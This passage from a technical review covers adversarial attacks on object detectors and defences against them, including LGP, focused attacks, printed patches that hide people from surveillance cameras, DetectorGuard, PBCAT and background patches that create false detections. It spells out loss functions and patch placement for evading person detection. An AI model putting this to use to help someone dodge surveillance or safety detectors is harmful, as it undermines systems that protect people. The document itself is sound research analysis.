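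The closest thing to a comparison at matched PSNR-B is a series of PGD attacks with smaller limits. On Oriented R-CNN, PGD with a limit of 1 brightness level had a PSNR-B of 47.6 and reduced mAP to 50.7, while LGP had a PSNR-B of 47.3 and reduced mAP to 4.0. On Faster R-CNN, LGP had a PSNR-B of 40.7, between those of PGD with limits of 2 and 3 levels. PGD reduced mAP to 14.3 with the 2-level limit and 8.0 with the 3-level limit, while LGP reduced it to 1.5.

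LGP as a whole is thus much more efficient than PGD for a given PSNR-B, but the two attacks also differ in their target boxes, losses and optimisers. The ablation separates some of these differences. All versions in the table below use the full three-part attack loss, and each cell gives the result for Faster R-CNN first and Oriented R-CNN second.

| Distortion penalty | Target boxes | mAP | FID |
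|---|---|---|---|
| Same price everywhere | Selected per object | 2.8 / 11.5 | 1.12 / 0.177 |
| Heatmap | Selected per object | 1.8 / 5.7 | 1.57 / 0.195 |
| Heatmap with updates | Selected per object | 1.5 / 4.0 | 1.96 / 0.268 |
| Heatmap with updates | All boxes before NMS | 3.1 / 5.7 | 2.18 / 0.338 |
| Heatmap with updates | Final detections only | 3.2 / 9.8 | 2.03 / 0.590 |

The heatmap and the updates each made the attack stronger but increased the distortion. If η is 1, the heatmap has this effect because it lowers the penalty for changes on objects without changing the penalty for the background, and a lower overall penalty allows more noise. A fair test would raise λ₂ until the attack with the heatmap was only as strong as the one without it, and then compare the distortion. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

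Selecting good target boxes for each object, by contrast, improved both the attack's strength and FID on both detectors. Knowing where the objects are clearly helped in choosing which predictions to attack, but there is weaker evidence that it helps in choosing which pixels to change.

Another result contradicts the case for the heatmap more directly. Li and colleagues replaced the heatmap penalty with ordinary clipping, as in TOG, apparently on Faster R-CNN. Without the object-wise limit, the attack was stronger (mAP fell from 1.5 to 1.1) and distorted the image less (PSNR-B rose from 40.7 to 42.3). They mention this as a way to strengthen the attack but do not discuss what it means for visibility.

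PSNR-B does not distinguish noise on a clear sky, where people notice it easily, from noise on a textured object, where they may not. IW-SSIM may even understate how visible noise is on smooth areas, because it gives them little weight. The argument about smooth backgrounds could therefore be right even though the scores do not support it. Ratings by human viewers would be a better test.

In the re-run by Zhou and colleagues, LGP's results varied with the detector and dataset. On Faster R-CNN with COCO images, LGP lowered mAP the most, to 1.5, compared with 3.4 to 17.8 for FGSM (a one-step attack), PGD, DAG and TOG. It also distorted the images more, with an IW-SSIM distance of 0.52, while the other four scored between 0.16 and 0.25 with a limit of 8 levels. On VFNet, LGP distorted the images more than TOG but left a slightly higher mAP (13.5 compared with 12.9). On Faster R-CNN with PASCAL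 VOC images, it caused the same distortion as PGD (0.21) and left a lower mAP (3.4 compared with 7.5).

The baseline results also depend heavily on the implementation. PGD with the same limit on the same type of detector scored 0.18 in this re-run but 1.15 or more in the tests by Li and colleagues. NumbOD itself selects high-quality boxes for each object, much as LGP does, but applies an ordinary limit of 8 levels to the whole image. It lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.4 with an IW-SSIM distance of 0.17, so an attack can be strong and cause little measured distortion without an object-wise limit.

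### Using the detector's confident outputs

Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, find the sensitive parts of an image without a heatmap. They start from the observation that nearly all of a detector's outputs are close to zero. For one photograph, RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, produced about 8 million class scores, and 99.98% of them were 0.05 or lower. The attacker ignores every score below a threshold t and lowers the rest by minimising

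$$FA(\hat{y},t)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\max(0,\hat{y}_{ij}-t)$$

where ŷ_ij is the score of candidate i for class j. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the sum, and a score of 0.3 adds nothing. The attacker takes sign-gradient steps within a fixed limit per pixel.

The same researchers added DETR in a later version, *Simplifying Adversarial Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Cilloni, Fleming and Walter, 2023). The table gives mAP on COCO after five steps. The limits of 0.02 and 0.1 correspond to about 5 and 26 brightness levels.

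| Detector | Clean | PGD, 0.02 | Focused, 0.02 | PGD, 0.1 | Focused, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.345 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.074 |
| SSD300 | 0.244 | 0.168 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.043 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.469 | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| DETR | 0.421 | 0.301 | 0.235 | 0.124 | 0.062 |

The focused attack was stronger in seven of the eight comparisons. On DETR with the small limit, the gain was modest, which Cilloni and colleagues attribute to its much smaller and denser output. The exception was Faster R-CNN with the small limit, where five focused steps did worse than PGD and worse than a single focused step, which left an mAP of 0.122. This may be because the attack stops lowering a score as soon as it drops below the 0.5 threshold, although the box still counts towards mAP. A single large step can push the score well below the threshold.

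The attacks in these results differ in their losses as well as in the outputs they select. A test of several thresholds on 500 images isolates the effect of the selection better. With five steps on Faster R-CNN, the attack worked best at a threshold of about 0.5 and was weaker at lower and higher values, so concentrating on confident outputs did help.

The effect on visibility was small. Cilloni and colleagues write that their method "drastically reduces" the noise in the background, but the average change per pixel was only 10% lower than with the standard attacks. On PASCAL VOC, PSNR was 30 decibels, compared with 28 for PGD. The method selects outputs, not pixels, and the sign-gradient steps still change pixels throughout the receptive field of each selected output. Cilloni and colleagues suggest that the reduction comes partly from successive steps cancelling each other out.

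### Objects the detector had already missed

Both attacks need to know where the objects are. LGP uses human-made labels by default, but an attacker can replace them with the detector's predictions on the clean image. Using the predictions made the attack stronger, lowering the mAP after the attack from 5.9 to 2.1 on TOOD and from 5.2 to 4.3 on S²A-Net. The focused attack needs no labels because it uses the detector's output at every step, starting with the predictions on the clean image.

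Whether LGP takes object positions from labels or from clean predictions matters when the detector misses an object even without an attack, such as a bicycle in deep shade. If LGP uses labels, the attacker still selects target boxes for the bicycle and pushes them towards background, although there is no detection to remove. If those boxes already count as background, the update rule also cancels the penalty there, so unnecessary noise on the bicycle is not penalized. If LGP uses clean predictions, it treats the bicycle as background, so the bicycle gets no target boxes and changes to its pixels receive the full penalty.

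In the focused attack, the bicycle's scores are below the threshold, so their derivative is zero and they do not affect the perturbation. If noise meant for another object raises one of these scores above the threshold, the next step starts to lower it. LGP with clean predictions has no such correction, because the attacker chooses the objects once, at the start, so the perturbation could make the detector find a bicycle it had missed.

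## Patches that hide people, and a defence that checks objectness separately (DetectorGuard, 2021)

LGP assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. A person who wants to pass a surveillance camera unnoticed can change only what the camera films, and cameras may not capture fine noise well. Such attackers usually accept a visible perturbation and use a printed patch with strong colours that covers a small part of the body.

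### Which score the patch lowers

An early example is a physical attack on YOLO by Yang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Building Towards “Invisible Cloak”* (2018). According to Nguyen and colleagues, it lowers the class confidence until the detector finds no person. The best-known version came a year later, when Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, which has a separate objectness score. Their loss has three terms:

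$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

L_nps measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. L_tv measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, and α and β are weights.

The patch always has the same position relative to the person's box, and one patch has to work on many different people. Nguyen and colleagues list the attack as image-specific, but it fits their own definition of a universal attack.

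Thys and colleagues compared three choices for the last term on Inria, a set of pedestrian photographs. They used the detector's output on the unaltered images as the reference, so recall without a patch is 100% by construction.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.6% |
| Lowers class score times objectness | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

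Covering part of the body with random noise hid 13% of the people. The class-score patch hid 10 percentage points more than the noise did, and the objectness patch hid 61 points more. Thys and colleagues observed that lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, optimised on the product of both scores, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person". Choi and Tian later found that attacking the objectness loss also did the most damage to YOLOv4.

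In the images where the patch failed, it was not aligned with the centre of the person, and the printed version also had to be in the right place to work. Thys and colleagues filmed people with the printed patch but give no success rate. They report that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Later work addressed transfer and speed. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues trained patterns to suppress the objectness scores of several detectors at once and tested them on posters and clothes. In *TransPatch* (2022), Wang, Cui and colleagues used a transformer to generate the patch. On two pedestrian datasets and one of stop signs, TransPatch succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points more often than earlier methods and took a tenth of the time to train. Nguyen and colleagues classify it as an attack on objectness, but two of its three target detectors, SSD and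 DETR, have no separate objectness output.

### Why the patch is usually on the person

A physical attacker controls few of the surfaces in view. Clothing moves with its wearer and stays in roughly the same part of the person's bounding box, whatever the background. A pattern on a wall helps only while the camera sees both the wall and the person, and its position relative to the person changes as they walk.

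Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues point out in *The Translucent Patch* that an attacker who puts patches on objects needs direct access to each object and a separate patch for each one. They instead put a translucent patch on the camera's lens, which removes both requirements but needs access to the camera.

Digital attackers have more freedom. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) says the DPatch patch can lie anywhere in the image, and reports that it reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0.02%. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reports that Lee and Kolter showed in 2019 that even a printed patch could hide objects far away from it. Xiang and Mittal therefore designed their defence for patches on the object, close to it and far from it.

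### Comparing the detector with a separate objectness map

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, alongside a second network that estimates only where there are objects. It then compares the two results for each part of the image:

| Detector | Objectness map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box | High | Keep the box |
| No box | High | Raise an alarm |
| Box | Low | Keep the box |

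An attacker who wants to hide a person without setting off the alarm has to fool both networks. The second network is much less accurate than a modern detector and misses many objects even without an attack. DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box in those cases, so the misses do not reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

The second network is a BagNet, a convolutional network in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 × 33 pixels. It turns a 416 × 416 image into a grid of 48 × 48 features, spaced 8 pixels apart. A window of 8 × 8 features slides over this grid, and at each position a classifier scores every object class and "background". DetectorGuard adds each window's scores to every cell the window covers, then keeps the highest object score in each cell and discards the class label. A cell becomes active if that score exceeds a threshold. This step does not use the background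 score, so raising it does not help the attacker.

Next, DetectorGuard deletes the active cells inside the detector's boxes, because the detected objects account for them. It raises an alarm only if the remaining active cells form a dense cluster. With the default settings, at least 24 of the 29 cells within 3 cells of some point must be active, so a few scattered errors do not set off the alarm.

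### How small receptive fields limit the patch

Along each side of the grid, a patch p pixels wide can influence at most

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the spacing between features. For a 32-pixel patch, k is (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8, so the patch can alter at most 64 of the 2,304 features. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels. That is wider than the whole image, and a patch near the centre could influence every feature.

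Even if a patch alters only a few features, one of them could contribute a huge negative score and cancel all the others, so DetectorGuard replaces every negative contribution with zero. If the 64 features in a window contribute 1 each to "dog", the window scores 64. A patch that controls 20 of them can reduce the score only to 44, which is still above a threshold of 32. A patch that controls 40 can reduce it to 24, which is below the threshold.

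A patch can therefore erase a larger share of the evidence for a small object than for a large one. An object of 100 × 100 pixels influences about 17 × 17 features, and the patch can alter at most 64 of them, or 22%. An object of 32 × 32 pixels influences only 8 or 9 features in each direction, so a patch on top of it can erase nearly all the evidence.

### What the proof covers

Xiang and Mittal certify objects one at a time, using test images with known boxes. They first check that the detector finds the object in the clean image. Then, for every allowed patch position, they set all the features the patch could influence to zero and recompute the objectness map. They certify the object if a dense cluster remains inside its box for every patch position.

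For a certified object, no pattern of that size at any of those positions can hide the object without triggering an alarm. Either the detector still returns a box that covers at least part of the object, or the cluster has no matching box and triggers the alarm. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, because the proof assumes the worst possible values for the altered features instead of testing particular attacks.

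The proof does not guarantee an accurate box or the right label. The certificate also requires the clean image and the object's true box, so someone operating a camera cannot determine which people in its footage have this protection.

### Certified results by patch position

Xiang and Mittal used a 32 × 32-pixel patch, which covers 0.6% of the image, and checked every patch position in 500 images per dataset. A patch counts as close if it is less than 8 feature cells (about 64 pixels) from the object. AP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that trigger an alarm when the detector's confidence threshold is set so that it finds 80% of the objects (60% on COCO). The last three columns give the share of objects certified at the same setting.

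| Detector and dataset | AP alone | AP with DetectorGuard | False alarms | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, VOC | 92.9 | 92.4 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 90.0 | 89.6 | 2.9% | 25.7% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| YOLOv4, COCO | 73.6 | 73.4 | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
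| YOLOv4, KITTI | 93.1 | 92.4 | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 89.9 | 89.1 | 1.4% | 31.6% | 11.0% | 2.1% |

The guarantee is weakest for patches on the object, the kind people can wear. On the KITTI driving scenes, it covers only one object in fifty against such patches. These figures are lower bounds. An object loses its certificate if a single patch position might allow an attack, including one where the patch covers a person's face. The remaining objects may still be hard to hide, but Xiang and Mittal did not measure how often actual attacks succeed. They show three images in which a patch hid every object from YOLOv4 while the objectness map stayed high enough to trigger an alarm.

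Even when the patch is far from the object, DetectorGuard certifies at most a third of the objects. A distant patch alters few of the object's features, so the main limit is probably the second network, which misses many objects in clean images. A small test on 50 images supports this explanation, since adding a second patch of the same size left the certified share at 27.3% for distant patches. For patches on the object, the second patch lowered the share from 8.7% to 3.1%. Two 24 × 24 patches on the object also lowered it to 3.1%, though their total area was only slightly larger than that of the single patch. Several small patterns on one person's clothes could therefore be harder to defend against than one larger pattern.

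Small objects cause much of the difficulty. About 15% of objects in VOC and 45% in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch. Dogs in VOC tend to be large in the picture, and DetectorGuard certifies about 60% of them against nearby patches. Shrinking the patch to 8 × 8, a sixteenth of the area, raised the certified share for patches on the object by only 2.8 percentage points, in a test that assumed a perfect detector on clean images. Because of the receptive field, a patch of that size still influences 5 × 5 features.

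Xiang and Mittal describe the loss of performance on clean images as negligible, which is true of AP, but the false alarms may matter more. At 10 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% means an alarm every six seconds on average, though the alarms would probably come in bursts because consecutive video frames look alike. Raising the threshold of the objectness map reduces false alarms but also reduces the number of objects that can be certified. The defence adds negligible computing time with two graphics processors and roughly doubles the total with one.

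### Errors that DetectorGuard does not catch

DetectorGuard ignores labels when it compares boxes with the objectness map. If a patch makes the detector label a person as a teddy bear, the box still accounts for the objectness, so DetectorGuard raises no alarm. Xiang and Mittal argue that a driverless car would stop for the obstacle anyway, but concede that labels matter for traffic signs.

DetectorGuard also lets fabricated objects through, because it keeps any box that has no objectness beneath it. This rule protects its accuracy on clean images. Xiang and Mittal propose checking each box with an additional robust classifier, which would address both problems, but they do not test this.

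An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose. DetectorGuard sets negative contributions to zero but puts no upper limit on positive ones, so a patch on an empty road could raise the objectness map as far as the attacker wants. When the alarm goes off, DetectorGuard returns no boxes for the image. A car could then hand control to its driver, but an unattended camera has no such fallback. Xiang and Mittal leave to future work a version that always returns boxes.

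### Training on patches and faint noise (PBCAT, 2025)

A defender can also change the detector itself, by training it to rely less on context or, as in Choi and Tian's objectness-aware training, on attacked images. Their perturbations were faint and could cover the whole image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined faint noise of this kind with stronger patches on the objects. (They are not the group that designed LGP.)

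In each training image, PBCAT gives every object's box a 50% chance of receiving a square patch near the box's centre. The patch's exact position is random, because the detector could use a fixed position to infer where the box is. For a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 parts and perturbs only the 32 where the loss has the largest average gradient, which cover about 8% of the box. Pixels in those parts can change by up to 64 brightness levels. The faint noise covers the whole image and changes each pixel by up to 4.

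Li and colleagues tested the trained detectors on three attacks that hide people, and computed all three against the defended detector. The first is the patch attack by Thys and colleagues. The second, AdvTexture, comes from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) and covers all of a person's clothing with a pattern that works whichever part of it the camera sees. The third, AdvCaT, makes the clothing look like ordinary camouflage. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN.

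| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only (an earlier method, AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(Two of the paper's tables give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture, apparently for the same model.)

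Training on square patches alone did not help even against patches. Adding faint noise raised AP under the patch attack from 35.4 to 72.8, so the largest gain against this on-object attack came from a perturbation that also covers the background. Li and colleagues did not test noise only inside the boxes, so it is unclear whether the background noise contributed. Selecting the parts with the largest gradients mattered most against the clothing patterns. When a random half of the parts was used instead, AP was 14.2 under AdvTexture and 59.0 under the patch attack.

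Ten defences of other kinds, such as finding and masking the patch, did worse than PBCAT on all three attacks, and none scored above 6 on either clothing pattern. Li and colleagues describe SAC as the best of the ten against the patch, at 57.1, but their table lists Jedi at 64.4. The comparison doesn't include DetectorGuard, a certified defence that allows any colours inside the patch and can run in parallel with the detector. Li and colleagues' criticism that certified defences are slow and handle only very small perturbations therefore doesn't fit DetectorGuard, though it may be true of the noise-averaging methods they cite.

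PBCAT slightly reduced accuracy on clean pedestrian photographs, from 96.2 to 95.4 AP. Under the patch attack, it raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 on DN-DETR, a detection transformer, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 on FCOS. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models, the usual targets of person-hiding patches, because the method needs an adversarially trained backbone and none was available for YOLO.

### Retraining the patch after each defence

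DetectorGuard's certificates hold for every pattern, including one optimised against the defence. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, so an attacker can compute a new patch on the trained detector, the defender can train on that patch, and the cycle can repeat. Bayer, Becker and colleagues repeated this cycle with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (January 2026). A first-order patch attacks the ordinary detector, a second-order patch attacks the detector trained on first-order patches, and they continued to sixth-order patches. YOLOv10 has no objectness output, so the attack lowers the confidence for "person" instead.

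Bayer and colleagues used either one or three new patches per round, and trained the detectors on either the latest patches only or all patches so far. They tested each detector on COCO with four patches not used in its training, placing some at the centre of people's boxes and others at random positions in the image. For comparison, they used plain grey patches of the same size, which reduced the ordinary detector's AP for people from 0.59 to 0.52 just by covering parts of the image.

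When each training round used one new patch and no earlier ones, the optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Detectors trained on the latest three patches were more robust to new ones but partly lost their robustness to older ones. For example, second-order detectors did worse against first-order patches than first-order detectors did. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this problem. On average, detectors from later rounds were more robust, but none of the training schemes fully restored AP to its level with grey patches.

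The patches also worked on 21 other YOLO detectors that had no adversarial training. When the defender had trained only on the latest patches, second-order patches transferred clearly better than first-order ones, but patches from later rounds were weaker again. When the defender had kept all earlier patches, patches tended to become stronger in later rounds, though not every round improved on the last. Bayer and colleagues could not tell whether the cycle would settle, partly because each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute. They also warn that other settings might produce stronger patches.

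They conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, but they trained their detectors on at most 15 finished patches. PBCAT instead computes new perturbations throughout training and adds faint noise, so it might resist patches better. Its main test already includes one extra round of attack, because Li and colleagues optimised the patches against the defended detector. In that test, AP on pedestrian photographs was still 18 points lower than without a patch, although some of the loss may be due to the patch covering the person.

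## Small background patches that create false detections (Li and colleagues, 2018)

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018) presents the standard example of an on-background attack. The attack adds faint noise to a few rectangles of background and leaves the objects unchanged, so an attacker can use it without altering the target. Li and colleagues are a different group from those that designed LGP and PBCAT.

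According to Li and colleagues, the noise makes the detector miss real objects and "dramatically" increases the number of false detections. The false detections were the main novelty, since most earlier attacks had only tried to hide or mislabel objects.

The "single shot module" in the title is the part of a detector that scores all candidate boxes in one pass. In Faster R-CNN this is the RPN, and in SSD or YOLO it is the whole detector. The attack is white-box but needs no human-made labels, because the attacker can treat the detector's output on the clean image as correct.

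### Three losses

For real objects, the attacker selects the candidate boxes that overlap an object with an IoU above 0.5 and score above 0.1 for its class. Two losses apply to these boxes:

$$L_{tpc}=-\sum_{j} z_j\log s_j^{\hat c} \qquad\qquad L_{shape}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j} z_j\,\|\Delta_j-\bar\Delta_j\|^2\Big)$$

Here z_j is 1 for the selected candidates and 0 for all others, and s_j^ĉ is candidate j's highest score for any class except the correct one. Δ_j contains the four numbers the detector predicts to place the box, and Δ̄_j contains the correct values.

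The class loss L_tpc raises the score of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. This lowers the correct class's score because the scores add up to 1. For example, if a candidate on a dog scores 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for background, the attacker raises the score for "cat", and the detector may mislabel the dog. An RPN has only the classes "object" and "background", so the runner-up is always background, and the same loss removes the proposal.

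The shape loss L_shape gets smaller as the predicted box moves away from the correct one. The detector may then classify the object correctly but draw a box that overlaps it too little to count as a correct detection.

To create false detections, the attacker uses a loss on empty candidates:

$$L_{fpc}=-\sum_{j} r_j\log s_j^{c'}$$

where r_j is 1 if the candidate overlaps no real object and has an IoU above 0.1 with one of the patches, and s_j^c′ is its highest score for any object class. An empty box that scores 0.03 for "person" adds 3.5 to the loss. If the attacker raises that score to 0.6, it adds only 0.5, and the detector reports a person on an empty patch of road.

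Because of the IoU condition, the loss raises scores only for boxes that are near a patch and not much larger than it. A box that contains a patch of 40 × 40 pixels can cover at most ten times the patch's area, or about 126 × 126 pixels. The fabrication attack in TOG, by contrast, raises scores for candidates all over the image.

### Where the patches go

The attacker first groups objects that are close together and gives each group three patches. A patch starts at 0.2 times the size of an object, in one of five shapes from square to moderately elongated. The attacker slides a window over the image and chooses the positions where the gradient of the combined loss is strongest. Patches may not overlap, and their distance from the objects must be at least 0.2 times the longest side of the largest object's box.

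At each later step, every patch grows by 2% of the image's shorter side (about 10 pixels in a 640 × 480 image) in the direction that adds the most gradient. The attacker then changes the pixels inside the patches along the gradient and repeats the process for up to 250 steps. The patches never shrink, and Li and colleagues do not report how much of the image the patches cover at the end, so we know only that they start small. Li and colleagues also state the distance rule only for the initial positions and do not explain how they keep a growing patch away from the objects.

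The attack ends early if no candidate on a real object still meets the selection criteria, or if the PSNR falls below 35 decibels for Faster R-CNN or 30 for one-stage detectors. If the limit applies to the pixels inside the patches, as the notation suggests, it allows typical changes of about 4.5 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, respectively. Attacks on one-stage detectors were allowed about three times as much squared error, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

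### Results on thirteen detectors

Li and colleagues tested the attack on five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors, using 2,000 randomly chosen images from COCO's 2014 validation set. As a control, they filled the same patches with random noise of the same strength. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for seven of the thirteen detectors.

| Detector and backbone | Clean | Random noise | Class loss | Shape loss | False-positive loss | All three |
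|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 33.9 | 27.9 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
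| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

Random noise changed mAP by less than two points on every detector and sometimes raised it slightly, so the damage comes from the computed pattern and not simply from disturbing the background. With all three losses, mAP fell by about 42% on average in both groups.

The false-positive loss worked better on one-stage detectors. Used alone, it lowered their mAP by 38% on average, compared with 24% for the class loss. The order was reversed on Faster R-CNN, where the false-positive loss lowered mAP by 20% and the class loss by 32%. This is probably because Faster R-CNN's second stage classifies each proposal again and can reject an empty one. The higher noise limit for one-stage detectors can't explain the reversal, since it applied to both losses.

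Li and colleagues similarly argue that the shape loss is less effective on two-stage detectors because the second stage corrects the boxes. Their results don't support this at an IoU of 0.5, where the shape loss lowered mAP by an average of 29% for Faster R-CNN and 30% for the one-stage detectors, even though the one-stage detectors received stronger noise.

Combining the class and shape losses gave almost the same result as the class loss alone. On YOLOv2, for example, mAP was 35.3 with both losses, 35.7 with the class loss and 26.9 with the shape loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the combined attack stops earlier because the distortion is limited. Alternatively, the class loss may outweigh the shape loss, because it adds a term for every box, while the shape loss always lies between 0 and 1 however many boxes it covers. This limited range does not weaken the shape loss when it is used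 alone, because the attacker rescales every step to the same length.

### Distance, object size and spacing

Li and colleagues also tested the five versions of Faster R-CNN with the patches moved away from the objects. The attack became weaker with distance, which they measured relative to the object's longest side. In one picture, the detector missed a person when the patches were at a distance of 0.2, but the person gradually reappeared in its detections as the patches moved to 0.6. The receptive field still covered the patches, but pixels near its edge usually have much less influence than those near its centre.

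This test used only the losses that target real objects. Li and colleagues left out the false-positive loss because they considered distance irrelevant to it. That is plausible, since the false boxes appear at the patch itself, but they therefore did not measure whether some parts of the background produce false boxes more easily than others.

Small objects suffered most. Li and colleagues sorted the objects into four groups by size and measured the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 before and after the attack:

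| Backbone of Faster R-CNN | Smallest objects | Second group | Third group | Largest objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19.5 → 4.4 | 29.2 → 6.1 | 35.5 → 17.4 | 64.1 → 60.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 → 2.7 | 29.6 → 6.2 | 39.5 → 14.2 | 70.4 → 64.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.3 → 3.7 | 32.3 → 6.6 | 39.1 → 9.1 | 68.9 → 47.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.0 → 4.6 | 30.8 → 7.7 | 41.7 → 11.1 | 72.0 → 43.2 |

The smallest objects lost between 77% and 87% of their score with these four backbones, and 93% with the fifth, MobileNet. For the largest objects, the loss rose from 5% with VGG16 to 40% with ResNet-152. Li and colleagues attribute the effect of size to context, since a receptive field of fixed width takes in more of a small object's surroundings. They do not comment on the increase from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but it fits this explanation because deeper networks have wider receptive fields.

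Part of the size effect may come from the placement rule. The minimum distance between a patch and an object grows with the object's size, so a patch can start 6 pixels from an object 30 pixels wide but must start at least 60 pixels from one 300 pixels wide. Small objects therefore tend to have patches closer to them in pixels. A test with patches at the same pixel distance from all objects would separate the effect of size from the effect of distance.

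The finding on object spacing is weaker. Li and colleagues divided the images into five sets by the average distance between objects. The number of patches per object fell from 3 in the set with the most widely spaced objects to 1.22 in the set with the closest. They conclude that one patch can disturb several neighbouring objects, so the attacker needs fewer patches when objects are close together. But the attack always gives each group of objects three patches. An isolated object forms its own group and gets all three, while two or three neighbours share them. The numbers therefore follow largely from the grouping rule and don't measure how many patches the attacker needed.

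### Transfer

The patches barely affected other types of detector. Those computed on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 49.0 on clean images to 48.5, a drop no larger than random noise can cause. Patches computed on YOLOv3 lowered that Faster R-CNN's mAP from 64.7 to 64.5.

Transfer was somewhat better between closely related models. Patches from YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv2's score from 46.6 to 39.9, and patches from the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN lowered the ResNet-101 version's score from 66.0 to 62.0. Patches computed directly on those two detectors lowered their scores to 22.3 and 36.2. Patches from SSD with VGG16 lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with VGG16 only from 62.4 to 60.3, so a shared backbone type was not enough for better transfer.

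UEA and OSFD transferred much better between detectors with similar backbones, but they distort features inside the backbone. Li and colleagues attack the final scores and boxes of one particular model. DAG also attacks final scores, and it too barely affected SSD300. The difference in transfer may therefore come from the loss, so it doesn't show that background perturbations transfer worse in general. Testing whether the region matters would require perturbing the objects and the background separately with the same loss and comparing the transfer.

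### What the mAP scores reveal about false positives

In an example from the conference version, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) show a false "TV" box with a confidence of 0.975 and a false "person" box with 0.780, both on empty background. Such boxes would rank above many correct detections. But neither that version nor the Li and colleagues poster on the same work gives the number of false boxes per image, with or without the attack. The evidence for a dramatic increase in false boxes is therefore selected pictures and lower mAP scores.

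Missed objects also lower mAP. The false-positive loss selects only empty candidates, but it can still cause missed objects because the noise also changes the features of objects nearby. *ContextShift* (2026) replaced backgrounds with plain colours, gradients or coarse noise, without any attack, and found more missed objects and fewer boxes overall.

In Faster R-CNN, an attacker can also cause missed objects by getting enough empty candidates ranked above those on real objects. Only the few hundred top-ranked proposals reach the second stage, so the detector misses the real objects even if the second stage recognises every empty proposal as background and returns no false boxes.

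The experiment with false "person" boxes shows that such side effects matter. The attacker raises only the "person" score of the empty candidates, and in one picture many false people appear in the background. On the eight one-stage detectors, mAP fell by about 8% on average, compared with 38% when the attacker could raise any class. Li and colleagues conclude that forcing a chosen class is harder.

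That conclusion does not follow, because AP is calculated separately for each class and a false "person" box can lower only the AP for "person". COCO has 80 classes, so even a fall in that AP from 100 to 0 would lower the mAP by only 1.25 points. Judged by mAP, an attack that filled every image with false people and left everything else alone would look nearly harmless.

All eight detectors lost more than 1.25 points, ranging from 1.9 on SSD to 7.9 on YOLOv2, with an average of 4.0. More than two thirds of the average loss must therefore come from classes other than "person". Either the noise weakened the detection of real objects, or it also created false boxes with other labels.

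False boxes probably explain much of the damage that the attack that can raise any class does to one-stage detectors. This attack lowered their mAP by 18 points on average, far more than the side effects in the "person" experiment, and false boxes with many different labels can lower the AP of many classes. The explanation is weaker for Faster R-CNN, where crowding out proposals could plausibly have caused the damage instead. For both types of detector, mAP doesn't measure how many false boxes each image had.

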